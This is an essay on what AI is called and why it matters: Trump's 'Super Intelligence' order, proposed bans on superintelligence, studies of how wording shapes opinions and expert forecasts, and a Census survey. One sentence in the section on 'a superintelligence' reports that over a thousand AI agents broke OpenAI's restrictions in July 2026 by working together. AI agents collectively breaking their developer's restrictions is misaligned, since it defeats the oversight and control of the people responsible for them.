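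If Congress banned "Super Intelligence" as Trump's order uses the term, it would outlaw all three systems, along with chess programs, fraud detection at banks and probably the government's own America.gov, a website that uses models from Google and xAI to answer questions about public services. A ban on artificial superintelligence is meant to stop only the third system, and perhaps some successor of the second.

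A court is unlikely to make this mistake, because both bills define their terms and a judge would use those definitions. The confusion is more likely in politics, where an opponent could tell voters that Sanders wants to ban the technology in their email and quote the government's official terminology in support. The Statement on Superintelligence is especially easy to misrepresent this way, because its demand doesn't define "superintelligence".

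An accountant could make the opposite mistake and assume that the SEC's statement on Super Intelligence in financial reporting concerns machines far beyond human ability. The accountant might then ignore the statement because the firm only uses software to match invoices, even though that software may well be Super Intelligence under the order's definition.

The administration doesn't always use the term for all AI. On the day Trump signed the order, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter describe it as a voluntary agreement under which companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is therefore limited to frontier models, while the order's definition of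 Super Intelligence also includes spam filters.

### The definition due in November

The order gave Trump's science adviser sixty days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" to the president. He also had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, and suggest changes to other laws that use the old term. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal, and no news report seems to have confirmed by early December that Trump had received it.

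The order requires the adviser to provide a definition that "reflects the capabilities" Trump describes in his reasons, which suggests a narrow one limited to the most advanced systems. But agencies would then need another name for spam filters and other ordinary AI, because Trump has told them not to say "AI". A broad definition would avoid this problem but cover many systems that have none of those capabilities.

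A narrow definition could also weaken existing laws. If Congress adopted one and replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the statutes, those laws would no longer cover ordinary AI. Companies that sell less advanced systems might welcome that, even if they disliked the name. Arnold & Porter advise companies to watch for the proposal because a new definition could change which products the laws cover. Such a definition will probably be hard to pass in a Congress that Democrats control.

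### "Super Intelligence Dialogue" or "AI Dialogue"

The United States had used the new name in diplomacy a few days before the order. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios and Reuters reported. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it, and the Chinese statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as the Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

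The two names probably refer to the same talks about the same technology. Trump's order, signed four days later, made "Super Intelligence" mean AI in official American usage, so the Chinese name is a fair translation of the American one. Each government could also use the name it preferred at home without persuading the other to adopt it.

The difference would matter more if the two countries tried to negotiate limits on machines far beyond human ability. Sanders and Casar want to make it American policy to seek international agreements against artificial superintelligence. Under the order's definition, a treaty on "Super Intelligence" would cover all AI, so an American negotiator who proposed one would have to add a narrower definition to exclude systems such as spam filters.

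## How wording changes what people assume and forecast

People who argue about these names mostly assume that a name affects what others believe. Samuel and Altman thought "artificial" made machines sound phony, and Trump wants "Super Intelligence" to convey how much the machines can do. Experiments testing some of these assumptions suggest that wording affects opinions of AI less than many critics fear, although experts' forecasts differed by almost seventy years between two similar survey questions.

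### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers fooled themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs, which he called "wishful mnemonics". In a passage that Bender and Inie (2026) quote in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, he imagines a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND", and so assumes what they ought to prove. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something.

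Suppose the loop looks up each question in a table and prints the stored answer. It does the same thing whether it is called "UNDERSTAND" or "G0034", but a researcher who reads "UNDERSTAND finished" on the screen all day may start to believe that the program understands. With "G0034", the researcher has only the program's behavior to judge by. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) notes that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later used McDermott's phrase for one of several common fallacies about AI.

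McDermott also made fun of the name General Problem Solver, which Newell, Simon and Shaw gave to a program that solved puzzles. He thought "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have caused less excitement. Newell and Simon had avoided the name "artificial intelligence" for years, but they gave their own program an even more ambitious one.

The linguist Emily Bender and the computing researcher Nanna Inie apply McDermott's complaint to the whole vocabulary of AI. They object to "intelligence", to verbs such as "think" and "understand", and to "hallucinate" for a chatbot's false statements. They also object to sentences that present the system as the actor, such as "the model creates realistic video", because these hide the people who built and used it. They think such language leads people to trust systems too much and makes it harder to hold companies responsible for harm. They suggest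 describing what people use a system for, and asking what it is "good for" instead of what it is "good at".

Emily Tucker, who directed a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school, announced in 2022 that she would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) reports that she feared the public would assume the technologies were more capable than they are. Inie and her colleagues, who include Bender, write "probabilistic automation" instead.

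Switching to "machine intelligence" would do little to satisfy any of these critics, because they object mainly to the word "intelligence". Both terms contain it, though "superintelligence" makes the stronger claim.

### Ten names for the same system

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested how changing only a system's name affects people's judgments of it. In their first experiment, 397 people, mostly British, each saw one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model", and learned nothing else about the system. They rated how complex, familiar, competent and humanlike it seemed, among other things, and judged whether it would do better or worse than a person at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

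People rated "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most of the other terms, and as harder to control than a "computer" or a "robot". They also rated it as more competent than "machine learning" or a "decision support system". The choice of term accounted for 44 percent of the variation in ratings of familiarity, 18 percent in ratings of competence and 14 percent in ratings of human likeness.

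Bender and Inie argue for avoiding the term "artificial intelligence", citing research showing that people associate it with high competence. But Langer and colleagues found that people also considered a "computer" and a "computer program" relatively competent, so a name can suggest competence without the word "intelligence". When people compared the system with a human at the thirteen tasks, the name made no significant difference. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have led people to understand every term simply as "not a human".

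In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker called Chris. In the story, a system either assigned him a machine part to check or judged his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. The system had one of six names, or a human manager made the decision instead.

Langer and colleagues report that people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". This is the opposite of what we would expect if the name "AI" made people trust a system too much. The researchers describe the difference as an overall effect, but because of how they set up their regression, it strictly applies only to judging a worker's performance. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for that task and the worst for assigning work, so it would be hard to choose a name that makes people trust a system more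 in general.

Each version had only about forty readers, so the experiments could have missed modest effects. They also took place before ChatGPT, and people may associate different things with "artificial intelligence" now that many of them use it every day.

### Humanlike descriptions

Inie and colleagues tested descriptions rather than names. They invented sixteen products in eight pairs and wrote two short pitches for each product, one with humanlike language and one without. Each of the 954 participants saw all eight pairs, with the humanlike pitch used for one product in each pair, and chose the product they would trust more or expect to work better.

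When participants chose for themselves, they picked the product with the humanlike pitch 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51 percent, which could easily be chance. The results varied from one pair of products to another. In the first of two studies, one pair was re-Commender, which dealt with hobbies, and IntelliTrade, which dealt with finances. When re-Commender had the humanlike pitch, 74 percent chose it, compared with 58 percent when IntelliTrade had the humanlike pitch. For a pair of drones, people were less likely to choose the one with the humanlike pitch.

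Some of these differences may be real, but a few would probably appear by chance among so many comparisons. The design also made it hard for wording to change people's choices when one product was much more attractive. About 81 percent of participants preferred a shopping assistant called Shoppr to its rival, whichever was described as humanlike. And because participants had to choose one product, someone who distrusted both still counted as trusting one of them. Several said they had picked the one that would do less damage if it failed.

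Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, avoided both problems by measuring how people's opinions changed. They analysed responses from 815 Americans who answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered similar questions. The articles covered either language models or systems that recommend films and products. Some people read that nobody fully understands how language models "think", while others read the same about "the mechanisms behind them".

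The humanlike wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the other.

A separate group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared it to nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and were less confident that testing could make it safe. For the effect on society, the data were about 147,000 times more likely if reading the articles had changed opinions than if it had not. For safety testing the figure was 37, and that shift is less certain because people answered different questions about testing before and after reading.

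The most meaningful negative result is that humanlike language did not change people's opinions about AI's effect on society, because the comparison shows that those opinions can change in one sitting. Even the alarming articles didn't seem to change how much responsibility people assigned to developers, or whether they expected AI to replace workers, so it is hardly surprising that changing a few verbs didn't either.

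Hou and colleagues also mention a 2025 study in which Dorsch and Deroy found that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" or "reliable" made no overall difference to how people judged it. All of these studies measured immediate reactions, and the effect could be larger if people hear every day for years that a chatbot "understands" them.

Two differences may explain why Langer and colleagues found effects when the others mostly did not. First, Langer's first group of participants knew only the name, whereas participants in the other studies could read about what a system did. Second, Inie's and Hou's teams did not change the name itself. Hou's texts refer to "today's AI boom" in both versions, and some of Inie's products have "AI" in their names in both pitches. The term "AI" may therefore still mislead people who know nothing else about a product, including many who read about it in a headline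 or an advertisement.

### Is "AI" good enough?

In January 2024, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, defended the term "artificial intelligence" in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (Willison, 2024). He agreed that the systems aren't intelligent in the way people are, but he thought people needed a shared name and already understood "AI" well enough. He had tried the more accurate "large language models" and found that he had to explain it in every article.

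The post annoyed people who had spent time arguing against the term. Two days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he apologised for calling their argument unhelpful. He wrote that there were many good reasons to dislike "AI" and that using it was a personal decision. He had decided to spend his own time explaining what the systems can do.

His first post also recommended telling people who confused ChatGPT with the machines in films that it "isn't AGI", which he thought nobody could dispute. Less than three years later, Greg Brockman suggested that OpenAI's newest model might qualify as AGI, so the term no longer works well as a name for AI that doesn't exist yet.

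Willison's original post also includes a reply from another programmer, Glyph Lefkowitz, who thinks marketers use "AI" precisely because the public misunderstands it. Investors and customers expect more from a product with that label. If he is right, the name can be widely understood in one sense and still mislead people about what they are buying.

Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) argue in *LLMs in the Real World* that using one name for many systems makes them all seem alike. They visited an American emergency call centre that had started using software to translate text messages in 55 languages. The software company had given the staff no accuracy data. Two of the visitors tested it in their native languages, Arabic and Nepali. It handled only formal Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages, and it could read Nepali only in its traditional script, although most local Nepali speakers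 text in Latin letters.

Someone who thinks of both translation programs and chatbots as "AI" might assume that a translation program is as flexible as the best chatbot. But a better name probably wouldn't have helped much. Even with a specific and accurate name like "machine translation", the staff would have needed test results to learn about the problem with the Nepali script.

In an interview that Willison (2023) quotes, the writer Ted Chiang says that choosing a phrase other than "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s might have avoided much of today's confusion. Nobody can check this, but some confusion would probably have arisen anyway once machines could hold a conversation, since people tend to treat anything that talks as if it had a mind.

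### Two dates for nearly the same event

Wording seems to matter much more when researchers ask experts about the future. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some machine-learning researchers when there would be "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and others when there would be "full automation of labor". It told both groups to disregard the advantages of being human and whether anyone would adopt the machines.

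| Question | What has to happen | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 2037 | 2116 |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* still cited 2047 and 2116 in June 2026. Those dates are useful for studying the effect of wording, but they are poor evidence of what researchers expect now, because the field has changed so much since 2023. The answers were already changing quickly in 2023, since the dates for a 50 percent chance had been 2060 and 2164 a year earlier.

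The gap of 69 years is strange because the first event seems to guarantee the second. A nurse's job consists of tasks such as drawing blood, keeping records and calming frightened patients. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do all of these, and deciding which to do next is also a task. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. If $T_H$ is the date of HLMI and $T_F$ is the date of full automation, then

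$$P(T_F \le 2047) \ge P(T_H \le 2047) = \tfrac12$$

So anyone who gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047 should give full automation at least the same chance by then. But the researchers who answered the question about full automation gave it a 50 percent chance only by 2116.

This suggests that the same group of experts would give very different dates depending on which question they were asked. It doesn't show that any individual researcher was inconsistent, because different people answered the two questions. Someone can quote 2047 to make the future sound close or 2116 to make it sound distant.

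The cause of the gap is harder to establish. "Full automation of labor" may make people think of unions, laws and slow employers, even though they are told not to. "All occupations" may also prompt them to look for the one job that machines will never do, whereas "every task" is too abstract for that. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Researchers who got the second set began with questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Only those who got the first set had to assume that science would continue without serious disruption.

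The difference between a job and its tasks could hardly account for a gap of 69 years, particularly since both questions exclude the advantages of being human. A job may involve more than a list of tasks. For example, a surgeon also takes responsibility when something goes wrong.

The gap also doesn't show which date is better. HLMI may sound too easy to achieve, or thinking about particular jobs may make people too cautious. AI Impacts also found an effect unrelated to definitions: researchers' answers implied later dates when the survey named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a year. Forecasts that change this much with how the question is asked are a weak basis for planning, whichever term the survey uses.

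### "A superintelligence" and the day it arrives

"Superintelligence" can be a mass noun, like "electricity", or a count noun, like "person". The company Safe Superintelligence uses it the second way when it says it wants to build "a safe superintelligence". It is natural to ask what a superintelligence would want and whether it would obey anyone, but much odder to ask the same about electricity.

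Some critics think this picture of a single being has distorted the whole debate. *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, traces the picture to Vinge's essays and novels of the 1990s, in which AI quickly passes human level and develops its own interests. Humanity then either dies out or lives like gods with superhuman servants. The essay calls it a scandal that this dream still shapes discussion of AI.

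Good was already writing about a single machine, the "first ultraintelligent machine", in 1965, and only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence was a machine on its own.

AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* makes a related objection, that the word treats intelligence as a single quantity that a machine can have more of. It relies on the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that all intelligence is specialised for particular problems. He thinks a human brain in an octopus's body would probably struggle to live as an octopus. Chollet also described the AI of the time as extremely narrow, good at playing Go or sorting pictures. That description no longer fits the best models, which can write software, translate and do research mathematics. But his octopus argument doesn't depend on that description, and current models are still much better at some things than others.

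In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposes a picture that fits the plural better. He describes a large collection of AI services, each built for a limited job, including some that would help develop new services. Together they could do everything people expect from a superintelligence, without any one of them having plans of its own.

The choice between these pictures affects what people worry about. With one agent, the main question is whether its goals are safe, but with thousands of services, it may matter more who controls them and what happens when they interact. The agents that broke OpenAI's restrictions in July 2026 don't fit either picture neatly, because there were more than a thousand of them but they worked together.

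Defenders of the singular can reply that it doesn't have to mean one agent. Bostrom's definition includes collective superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues allow an ASI to consist of millions of instances, and Zuckerberg wants everyone to have a superintelligence of their own. The singular may also be accurate if the first system to far exceed human abilities could prevent others from catching up, but that claim needs an argument separate from the choice of wording.

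The series from narrow AI to AGI to ASI has a similar effect, because it suggests that each level will arrive on a particular day. Surveys reinforce this when they ask for a year. If machines overtake people at 95 of 100 important tasks by 2035 and at the last five only in 2100, someone who defines AGI as outperforming people at "most tasks" would date it to 2035 at the latest, while someone who requires "every task" would date it to 2100, even though they agree about what will happen. Most of the practical changes would probably come by 2035, but a reader who saw only the 2100 date wouldn't know that.

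Levels can still be useful. A law that bans some systems and permits others has to draw a line somewhere, even on a continuum. And if Vinge was right that machines will be as smart as people "only briefly", the level would mark a rapid change.

None of the experiments described above compared "a superintelligence" with "superintelligent systems", or a series of levels with a continuum. The closest is Hou and colleagues' study, in which one version of the text described recommendation systems that "make predictions" and the other described algorithms that "companies use to make predictions". Making the system the actor in the sentence did not make people more worried about losing control of AI, which counts a little against the argument from grammar. But the result is limited, because few people imagine a film recommendation system taking over the world under either description. A better test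 would give people the same forecast about superintelligence in the singular and in the plural, then ask how many systems they had pictured and whether those systems had goals.

### Essentially contested concepts

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people will never stop disagreeing about some concepts, and not because they are confused. He called these "essentially contested concepts" and gave democracy and art as examples. Calling a country democratic describes how it works and usually also praises it. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections and courts and still disagree about whether it is a real democracy, because they differ on which facts matter most.

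*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies this to AGI. Calling a machine intelligent gives it credit for something, and intelligence has many parts that people can rank differently. People keep having to reconsider what the word covers as new machines appear. The opposing sides know that they disagree and use the disagreement to their advantage. For example, OpenAI's chief executive has questioned whether the term "AGI" is useful while his company raises money on the promise of building it.

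The paper uses several kinds of definition of AGI to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim holds if AGI means good performance on tasks, but not if it means reaching a certain level on Google DeepMind's scale, matching an educated adult across a full set of psychological tests, or learning new skills efficiently. If AGI means being able to replace workers, the claim can't be settled without evidence from the labour market.

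The facts about the systems were the same each time. They dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer models might well pass more of the tests. The paper's author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that others need to repeat the exercise.

Gallie also set a condition that is harder to meet, which is that people who dispute a concept must all look back to a shared example they agree deserves the name. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets this condition. The human mind is the obvious candidate for the shared example, since most definitions of AGI use it as the standard, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that people are generally intelligent.

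People may also disagree about "AGI" simply because it has several meanings, as "bank" does. If that were the whole problem, they could settle it by using separate terms, such as "task AGI" and "economic AGI". They might accept that in a scientific paper, but not in a contract under which one party loses valuable rights as soon as AGI exists. This suggests that some of the dispute is over what comes with the word, such as money and prestige, which testing can't settle.

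Gallie's idea fits the technical sense of "superintelligence" less well, because that sense implies no praise and so suits campaigners and companies alike. It fits Trump's "Super Intelligence" much better. According to the text of his order in Hindustan Times, the new name captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. An engineer can measure capabilities, but promise depends partly on what people hope for, so someone who expects AI to do more harm than good could accept all the government's test results and still reject the name.

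Once people have agreed on a definition for some purpose, tests can show whether a system meets it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that suits the purpose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* follows his approach and adds that people should ask who wrote a definition, who profits from it and who can change it. That seems sensible when the size of a company or the reach of a law may depend on the term.

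### Polls and a government survey

Polls comparing how people react to "AI", "superintelligence" and "Super Intelligence" are hard to find. Trump's own online vote didn't compare these three terms. Gândul's *Trump vrea să schimbe termenul de „inteligență artificială”. Ce variante oferă* (roughly, "Trump wants to change the term 'artificial intelligence'. The options he offers") lists the options as "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence, but NOWnews' *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」！民調僅25%挺他 法律效力也成謎* (roughly, "Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence'; only 25 percent support him in a poll, and its legal force is unclear") lists them as "Super" and "Superior". Either way, the voters were people who follow Trump and chose to take part, so the result is weak evidence of what Americans in general think.

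NOWnews also reports a Quinnipiac poll from late September 2026, in which 25 percent of respondents approved of how Trump was handling AI and 58 percent did not. This was a proper national poll, but it didn't compare the names, and the 25 percent doesn't measure support for "Super Intelligence".

The best evidence so far comes from a Census Bureau survey that may have accidentally tested the new name. The Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they use AI. To comply with Trump's order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* compares the results of two consecutive surveys in the autumn.

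| Does the business use it? | Previous survey | 19 October to 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

The obvious explanation is that the new name confused people. A bakery owner who was sure she didn't use AI might be less sure about Super Intelligence, particularly if she didn't read the note. Businesses that do use AI would be more likely to recognise it under either name, which would explain why "yes" answers hardly changed.

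But nobody has shown that the name caused the jump. According to an analysis cited by IBTimes UK, the bureau's files don't show when the new wording began. If it began before the earlier survey, it can't easily explain a jump between the two surveys. The surveys also went to different businesses. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the bureau contacts 200,000 businesses at a time and returns to each one only every twelve weeks. Groups that large should be similar, but comparing the same businesses before and after the change would be safer.

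An earlier change to the question, which Willison also describes, shows that a definition can matter much more than a name. Until the autumn of 2025, the bureau asked whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services. It then began asking about any business function, so a factory that used AI only to write job advertisements could answer "yes". When the figures resumed in February 2026, they were higher for firms of every size, and Willison marks the old and new series as not comparable.

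The Census Bureau could test how the new name changes businesses' answers by asking a random half of the businesses in one survey about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "Super Intelligence", but Trump's order probably doesn't allow this.
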